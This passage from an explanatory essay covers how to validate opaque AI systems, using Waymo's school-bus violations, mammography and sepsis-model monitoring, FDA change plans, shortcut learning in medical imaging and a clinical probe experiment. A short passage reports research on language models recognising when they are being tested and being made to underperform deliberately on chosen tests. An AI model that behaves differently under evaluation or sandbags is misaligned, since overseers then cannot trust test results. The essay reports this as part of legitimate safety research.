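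A fix that works only on the logged incidents may have been fitted too closely to them. Engineers should test it on variations of each incident, changing the light, the make of bus, the side from which the car approaches, or whether another driver overtakes. In this case they should also include wrong answers from remote operators. Withholding some of the logged failures from the people who write the fix helps make the test fair. Engineers also need to check that the new software does not cause a different problem, such as waiting indefinitely beside a parked bus or blocking an ambulance.

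Tests with real buses help, but only with the situations testers think to arrange. Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. A district official said two or three more violations followed the test.

The last step is to count how often the cars meet a stopped school bus after the update and how often they pass it illegally. As with fatal crashes, a clean record does not rule out failures. If the cars make no illegal passes in 300 independent encounters, their failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ is about 5%. At that rate, a fleet that met 500 stopped buses a week would commit an average of about five violations a week.

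A clean record may not even show that the fix helped, because the old software might have produced the same record by chance. The last column of the table gives the probability of this if the old software failed once in 300 encounters.

| Encounters with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of this record with the old software |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 72% |
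| 300 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 900 | 0.33% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.004% |

These figures are too optimistic if the encounters resemble each other. If a car meets the same ten buses at the same ten stops every morning for 30 days, it has 300 encounters but may have little more than ten independent tests. With only ten independent tests, zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

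NHTSA requested most of the evidence this requires in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025. The agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the denominator for a failure rate. It also asked for the exact software version in each incident, video from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, the results of all related tests, and any changes planned for the next 120 days. With the number of encounters and incidents for each version, NHTSA could calculate whether the failure rate fell in November, in March or not at all. The public cannot calculate this without the same figures.

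Companies can also restrict a service while they test a fix. Faisal, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that California regulators barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after the cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them. A pause during school travel times would have protected children in Austin, but it would have stopped the company from collecting evidence about the fix on real roads. Cars with test drivers behind the wheel could have collected some of that evidence.

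### Monitoring a diagnostic system

The school buses had cameras that filmed passing cars, so the district could recognise a violation at once. A hospital usually has no such record of a missed tumour and has to combine several weaker checks.

A drift alarm compares current inputs or outputs with their normal range. Suppose a system usually flags 26 of the 200 mammograms a hospital takes each day, or 13%. The number would rarely exceed 40 by chance. If an upgrade to the X-ray machines tripled the rate, as happened in the UK data, the system would flag about 78 mammograms, and counting them would reveal the problem on the first day.

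The same count would not reveal a serious loss of sensitivity. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, about 8 women in every 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or diagnosed before the next round. At that rate, the 200 mammograms would include 1.6 cancers a day. If the system's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would flag one fewer woman about every six days, which nobody would notice amid the normal daily variation.

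*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) compared alerts from Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020. Counting alerts made the change clear, but it could not show whether the model was wrong more often, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis and many of the patients were very ill.

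To find out, clinicians have to review a sample of cases. Reviewing a random sample of both alarms and clear results avoids partial verification, but it uncovers missed disease slowly because so few women with clear mammograms have cancer. It is better for finding common faults, such as poor images or measurements of the wrong part of a scan.

Periodic retesting means running the system again on cases with known answers. A locked model should produce the same outputs on a fixed set of old cases, so any difference shows that someone has changed the model or the software around it. Because the cases stay the same, this test cannot detect changes in patients or equipment. A hospital therefore also needs recent cases, with diagnoses from biopsies or a cancer registry. These take time to accumulate. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year would have about 160 cancers to test against, and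 chance could move the measured sensitivity by 6 percentage points in either direction. It would also have to wait up to two years for the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

Alarms are of little use if nobody has to act on them. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation should decide before release which results would lead it to restrict or withdraw a system, and name the person who would make that decision. This is sensible because a hospital that already relies on a system has a strong incentive to explain away poor results.

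### Approved change plans and suppliers' updates

Developers want to improve a model after release, but a new FDA review for each update could take months. Congress addressed this in 2022 by letting the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the developer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update;
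- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, a developer might plan to retrain a mammography model for new X-ray machines. The plan could require the new version to find at least 85% of the cancers in a sealed test set, with a separate minimum for women with dense breasts. If the new version meets these criteria, the developer can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the developer wants a change outside the plan, such as using the model on a different disease, the usual rules apply. Similarly, the EU AI Act does not require a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance.

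Such a plan can work well when the developer controls the model. But some medical products use a language model that another company runs on its own servers and may update for reasons unrelated to medicine. Konrad and colleagues mention a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. In a diagnostic tool, the same change could make the model endorse a doctor's mistaken first guess, even if the product's own software stayed the same.

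The device company can reduce this risk by paying for access to a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing one, with enough time to run the full set of tests on the replacement. The company can also run both versions on the same live cases for a few weeks and have clinicians review those where the answers differ, which takes much less work than reviewing all of them. If the supplier won't offer a fixed version or advance notice, the device company cannot guarantee that the product in use is the one it tested.

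### How much monitoring takes place

The most widely quoted figure comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which examined public FDA documents for 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Konrad and colleagues cite this review as evidence that monitoring is weak. But companies submit these documents before a device goes on sale, so the documents would not mention monitoring that began later. Some of the other 91% of devices may therefore be monitored.

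Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% said they had checked the models' accuracy on local data. Some may have checked only once, at installation, so this figure does not show how many hospitals would notice a later decline.

Recalls reveal some faults. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. However, a low recall rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone has to notice a fault before a company can recall the product.

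The FDA also collects reports of harm and malfunctions from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 of these reports about devices that use machine learning, submitted between 2015 and October 2021. Of these, 16% described harm to a patient. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image or a missing file, contributed to 82%. The person using the device can often see such problems.

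A wrong answer from a clear image is much less likely to be reported. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 80% reads mammograms from 100,000 women, of whom 800 have cancer. It misses 160 cancers even when it performs as its manufacturer promised, so a doctor who learns of one miss has no particular reason to report a malfunction. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the system misses 240, but each of the 80 additional misses looks just like the other 160. The reports also omit the number of scans, so the FDA could not calculate an error rate even if doctors reported every miss. Matching the system's results with a cancer registry would reveal the increase, but only after many of the women had been diagnosed.

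## When verification can replace understanding the model

Most of the checks described so far compare a system's outputs with what happened afterwards, and a validator can do them without knowing how the model works. Some philosophers and engineers think such checks are enough to justify using a system, while others think people should not rely on a model that nobody can inspect when lives are at risk.

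### The case for relying on results

Doctors have often used treatments successfully without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its workings are easier to follow will miss more disease, and the explanation it gets may not be true.

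The comparison with drugs is helpful but imperfect, because a successful trial of a diagnostic model is weaker evidence of how it will perform in other hospitals than a successful drug trial is. Aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital, but a new X-ray machine can suddenly change a model's results.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: tests against known answers, checks that a result does not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and the judgement of experts. They doubt that explanation methods can provide the same justification.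 If a second program describes what the first one does, someone has to establish that the description is accurate, and a convincing heat map is not evidence that it is. They still count transparency as useful additional evidence.

A doctor who has good reason to believe an output may still not know what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a reliable system that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, focusing on the gap between believing an output and being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several critics also questioned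 whether reliability can be an alternative to transparency.

Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. A system may be reliable for women in general but unreliable for women with dense breasts. A doctor has to decide which track record applies to a particular patient, and computational reliabilism does not settle that choice.

Konrad and colleagues turn the case for verification into a test that a regulator could apply. They accept that looking inside a model can provide valuable evidence, but call it a fallacy to make this the deciding condition for release. They want authorities to authorise specific uses of a model rather than the model in general, because its abilities can vary sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, management consultants did better with AI on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a task beyond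 the AI's abilities.

Their test has six components. The table includes the ratings they give to current practice in two fields.

| Component | What it requires | Medicine | Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the authorised use | High | Medium |
| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs by proof, observation or institutional review | High | Medium |
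| Monitoring | Someone would detect failures and drift after release | Low | High |
| Accountability | A named person or organisation is responsible | High | Medium |
| Contestability | People affected can obtain reasons and appeal | Medium | Low |
| Revocation | Triggers and procedures for withdrawing the system already exist | Medium | Medium |

For a particular use, each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

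score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A system with five components in place and no monitoring would have an average score of 0.83 but a minimum of 0, so the regulator would withhold authorisation. If the score is 1, the regulator may consider the system but does not have to authorise it.

This rule stops a company from offsetting a missing safeguard with extra testing. If a "low" rating counted as 0, no diagnostic system or driverless car would pass unless its operator did more than is usual in its field. That may well be the right result for a hospital that never checks its system after installation. But the score mostly reflects whether a safeguard exists, not how well it works. Waymo monitored its cars and had a procedure for fixing them, but the cars still passed school buses after the first fix.

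The lawyers Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) make a similar case in *Beyond Explainability*, arguing that validation is often more practical than explanation for complex systems. They add that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and that developers should pay for explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

### The case for models people can inspect

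*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people don't have to choose between an accurate model and one they can follow. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts about as well. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can check a defendant's age and record in a minute.

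Understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the errors they found in the data.

This argument is stronger for hospital records than for images. Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, although models there can also be made interpretable in some ways. Nobody has a three-rule model that finds tumours in mammograms. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. It was a black box mainly because it was proprietary, and outside researchers had to infer from its results that it was probably detecting doctors' suspicions. If Epic had published the factors and their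 weights, someone might have noticed this sooner.

A separate objection is that doctors owe patients reasons. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect AI systems to become more accurate than doctors, who would then have a professional obligation to follow them. But a doctor who cannot tell how a system reached its conclusion cannot explain the reasons behind it to the patient, who then has less information for deciding about treatment. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for MRI scanners they could not fully explain. They argue that patients need a discussion of the possible treatments and their risks, and that a system that offers only one treatment threatens a patient's autonomy whether or not anyone understands the system.

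The argument that verification can replace understanding is persuasive when a mammogram looks suspicious, because the patient will learn more from a biopsy than from any account of the network's calculations. It is weaker when a system decides who gets something scarce, such as an intensive care bed. No later test can show that the choice was fair, so a patient who was denied a bed needs to know which factors counted.

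The most direct safety objection is that a good record may be weak evidence of how a system will perform in untested conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This matched the patient records, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and most had survived. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see the weight on asthma and correct it.

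Defenders of verification can answer that the network was right about the question its developers had tested, and that the hospital would have used it to answer a different one. But testing that use directly would have meant sending asthma patients home and counting the deaths. Inspecting the model revealed the problem without putting anyone at risk.

### Models that recognise the hospital

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a clue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no medical connection to it. Shortcut learning is a good test of both positions because such a model can score very well.

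Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others. A model could therefore do well on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images just by identifying each image's source. The table gives the AUC of three networks and of a simple rule that ignores the images.

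| Model | New images from the hospitals it was trained on | Images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Network trained on Mount Sinai alone | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Network trained on NIH alone | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Rule that ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.861 | 0.5, since all have the same rank |

The researchers then trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed that it gave great weight to the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The markers were not essential, though. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

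This showed that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The network had learned to use the difference between the two hospitals, which didn't help it diagnose pneumonia in images from elsewhere.

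External testing alone would have exposed only part of this. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 shows that something was wrong with the combined network, but different patients or different ways of labelling the images could also have caused it. The networks trained at a single hospital showed no clear fall in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so chance could account for the differences. An easier test would have revealed more. When the researchers scored the combined network separately at each of the hospitals that supplied its training images, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. This test doesn't require a new hospital or a look inside the network, but someone has to suspect that the hospital matters to think of running it.

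External tests can miss a shortcut if it also works at the new hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain. A network that detects the drain instead of the collapse could pass at every hospital that uses drains, but miss the collapse in patients who have not been treated yet. Testing it on patients without drains would reveal the fault.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same problem in systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They examined several recently proposed models, according to the Allen School (2021), their computer science school at the University of Washington. Using explanation methods, they concluded that the systems relied mostly on confounding factors and not signs of disease. They warn that success on external data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. If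 images of sick and healthy people come from different places in both the original and the external data, the same shortcut can work in both.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one irrelevant feature, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, the data contain that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists. It found none of the shortcuts it tested for when applied to three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can find only shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

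### The same problem in current models

Shortcuts remain a problem in the newest medical models. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In pathology, these models turn microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers, and a developer then trains a small classifier on the numbers to recognise a disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an evaluation of ten such models. For all but one, researchers could tell from the numbers which medical centre an image came from, with 93% to 99% accuracy. When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with others from the same centre.

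Collecting images from more hospitals does not necessarily help. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with samples from more than 140 institutions, gives each combination of institution and cancer type a separate code for the source of its samples. A model that can recognise the source can therefore infer the cancer type from it. To make models less sensitive to differences between laboratories, the paper trains them further on the same pieces of tissue, stained and scanned in several ways.

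*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a model may contain information about the hospital without relying on it. In one experiment it describes, removing most of the hospital information from a pathology model's numbers lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for identifying the disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the model's ability to recognise the disease therefore did not depend on information about the hospital.

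Measurements of a model's internal numbers can still predict problems. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the PathoROB benchmark, which tests whether a model places images close together because they show the same kind of tissue or because they come from the same medical centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a related measure to 20 models. The researchers then trained classifiers on data in which the diagnosis was increasingly correlated with the medical centre. Models whose numbers reflected biology more strongly lost less accuracy. The relationship also held, though less strongly, for centres the classifiers had not seen, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85 in three datasets. A developer could use this measure, but not a record of past diagnoses, to reject a fragile model before building a diagnostic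 product on it.

Chest X-ray models still have the problem too. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits an X-ray to add signs of one disease. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia. Some of these changes may be reasonable because certain diseases occur together, and the program may alter more of the image than intended, but the change in the hernia prediction is harder to explain in these ways.

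### Where the comparison with human experts fails

Konrad and colleagues point out that nobody examines a surgeon's brain before letting them operate. Medical authorities rely on training, examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. If these are enough for people, it seems inconsistent to demand a full account of how a machine works. The comparison is fair but limited, because these safeguards work partly because of facts about people that may not be true of AI systems.

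A second radiologist can catch some of the cancers that the first one misses, because people make different mistakes, but a second copy of the same locked model will miss exactly the same ones. Copying also spreads a fault more widely. A surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, while the fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses was in more than 3,000 vehicles. However, copying also allows faster updates. Waymo installed new software across its fleet in less than two weeks, which is faster than any medical school could retrain 3,000 surgeons.

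Examiners also know roughly what a person who passes can do. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes and covers a tiny share of the situations a driver will meet. It works reasonably well because the candidate has spent at least 17 years learning that children run after balls and that people get hurt under cars. An AI system can drive well for thousands of miles without learning either. The Cruise car tracked a pedestrian correctly for 35 seconds and then drove on with her underneath, a mistake that no examiner would think to test for in a human driver. So a short test that is adequate for people covers much less of what could go wrong with a machine.

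The threat of losing a licence gives a surgeon a personal reason to be careful. This threat can't deter a model, so liability has to fall on the company that built it or the hospital that uses it. This is why Konrad and colleagues want a named organisation to be responsible for each use.

Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment by Needham and colleagues, who gave language models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can prompt or train language models to do badly on selected tests deliberately.

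Human candidates also behave differently under observation, but a learner cannot fake the ability to park, and examiners have long experience of how much nerves or good behaviour distort a result. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. The concern about systems behaving differently under test applies mainly to medical chatbots and other systems built on general models. A mammography network that turns an image into a score is much less likely to detect that it is being tested, although it may still do better on clean test images than on routine images.

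Reviewing a chatbot's real conversations partly helps, because patients' messages do not look like a test. Looking inside the model could help more. Konrad and colleagues accept that this is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden objective, and that it is necessary wherever no other method is reliable.

### What looking inside a model can deliver

People often cite a clinical experiment as an argument against relying on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, recommended urgent action in only 65 of the 144, a sensitivity of 45.1%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier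 that takes the model's internal numbers as input, which separated the hazards from the harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

The size of this gap is misleading because it is the difference between an AUC and a sensitivity. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison, and the probe was right in 96.3% of cases and the model in 70.3%, a difference of 26 points. The original scoring program also understated the model's sensitivity, because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the model's sensitivity rose to 72.9%, which reduces the gap to 25 points even by the researchers' own method.

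The probe may have used a shortcut. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that only recognised who had written the text would have an AUC of about 83%. The probe already scored 96.4% at the model's first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the wording alone was probably enough to separate most of the cases. The experiment shows that the model's internal numbers contained enough information to separate these cases, but not that the model had recognised the danger and failed to mention it.

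Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the numbers inside Qwen and a second model, Steerling-8B, while they were running.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B, as a control | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Changing hazard-related features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
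| Pushing one layer of Qwen towards its pattern for detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same kind of push at another layer, at higher strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method corrected 24% of the missed hazards, but that figure may be too high because the researchers calculated the direction of the push from the same cases on which they tested it. The counts also cover only hazards, so they do not show how many false alarms the method caused. The third method failed completely, but this is weak evidence against it in general because the researchers had only 400 cases to learn the features from.

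This is fairly good evidence that these methods cannot yet repair a small language model's clinical errors as it runs. Konrad and colleagues rightly conclude more broadly that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it. But a probe can be useful without correcting anything. Basu and colleagues suggest using one as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. Tools for looking inside a model need verification as much as the model does, so a hospital would first have to test the alarm on real messages. This study had only 12 real hazards, and even an alarm that caught all 12 could still miss up to 22% of hazards, at 95% confidence.

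Konrad and colleagues note that crash-reporting rules in driving check performance without access to a model's workings. A probe could still help engineers choose the right repair. If a car passes a school bus with its stop arm extended, a probe might show whether the network's internal numbers reflected the arm. If not, the engineers need to improve perception; otherwise, the fault probably lies in how the software uses the information.

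### When a track record is enough

Verification uses past cases to predict how a system will do in new ones. For this to work, people need enough results soon enough to notice a fault, and a reference standard that scores those results correctly. The new cases also have to resemble the old ones. Since no finite record rules out every error, people must be able to tolerate the errors that remain, and preferably to reverse them. A rough formula shows how these conditions combine when a system becomes worse without anyone noticing:

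harm before detection = extra errors per week × weeks until detection × harm per error

In cities where a robotaxi service has driven for years, counting crashes can reveal a fault in a new release. At the rates given earlier, Waymo's cars have about 2.6 injury crashes each week. If a new release doubled that rate, they would have about 21 in four weeks instead of 10 or 11, and a simple count would have a better than 80% chance of revealing the change. By then, the fault would have caused about 10 additional injury crashes.

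A screening programme might let an AI system clear mammograms with no human reading them. In the previous section's example, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% meant 80 more missed cancers for every 100,000 women. With that fall in sensitivity, a programme screening 100,000 women a year would miss about 1.5 more cancers each week. Cancers diagnosed between screenings might provide an earlier warning, but if the programme waited two years for complete follow-up, it would miss about 160 more cancers in the meantime.

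| Condition | Injury crashes of a robotaxi in familiar cities | Mammograms cleared with no human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Within days | Up to two years |
| Trustworthy reference standard | Injuries are fairly easy to establish; the human benchmark is less certain | A registry finds later cancers but cannot show which were visible at the time |
| Stable conditions | Same streets and climate, but the software changes | A new or upgraded X-ray machine can change the results |
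| Tolerable and reversible errors | Some injuries are permanent, but the rate is well below that of human drivers and the company can stop the fleet | A delay can make cancer harder to treat, and nobody may look again until the next screening |

The robotaxi meets these conditions well enough for a regulator to rely on its record of injury crashes without understanding the network, as long as someone checks each release. The same record is much weaker evidence of how safe the car would be in a city with snow. It also would not reveal a fault that hasn't injured anyone yet, such as the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

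The mammography system meets the conditions much less well. A screening programme could improve this by letting the system clear only the images with the very lowest scores, and by retesting it on known cancers whenever the programme changes a machine. Understanding the model better would also help, for instance by showing whether the score depends on the make of the machine, but current methods cannot rule out a missed tumour. For now, it is probably safer to have at least one radiologist read every mammogram, as in the Swedish trial. For cancers that a radiologist can see, this shortens the wait for feedback from as much as two years to a few days.
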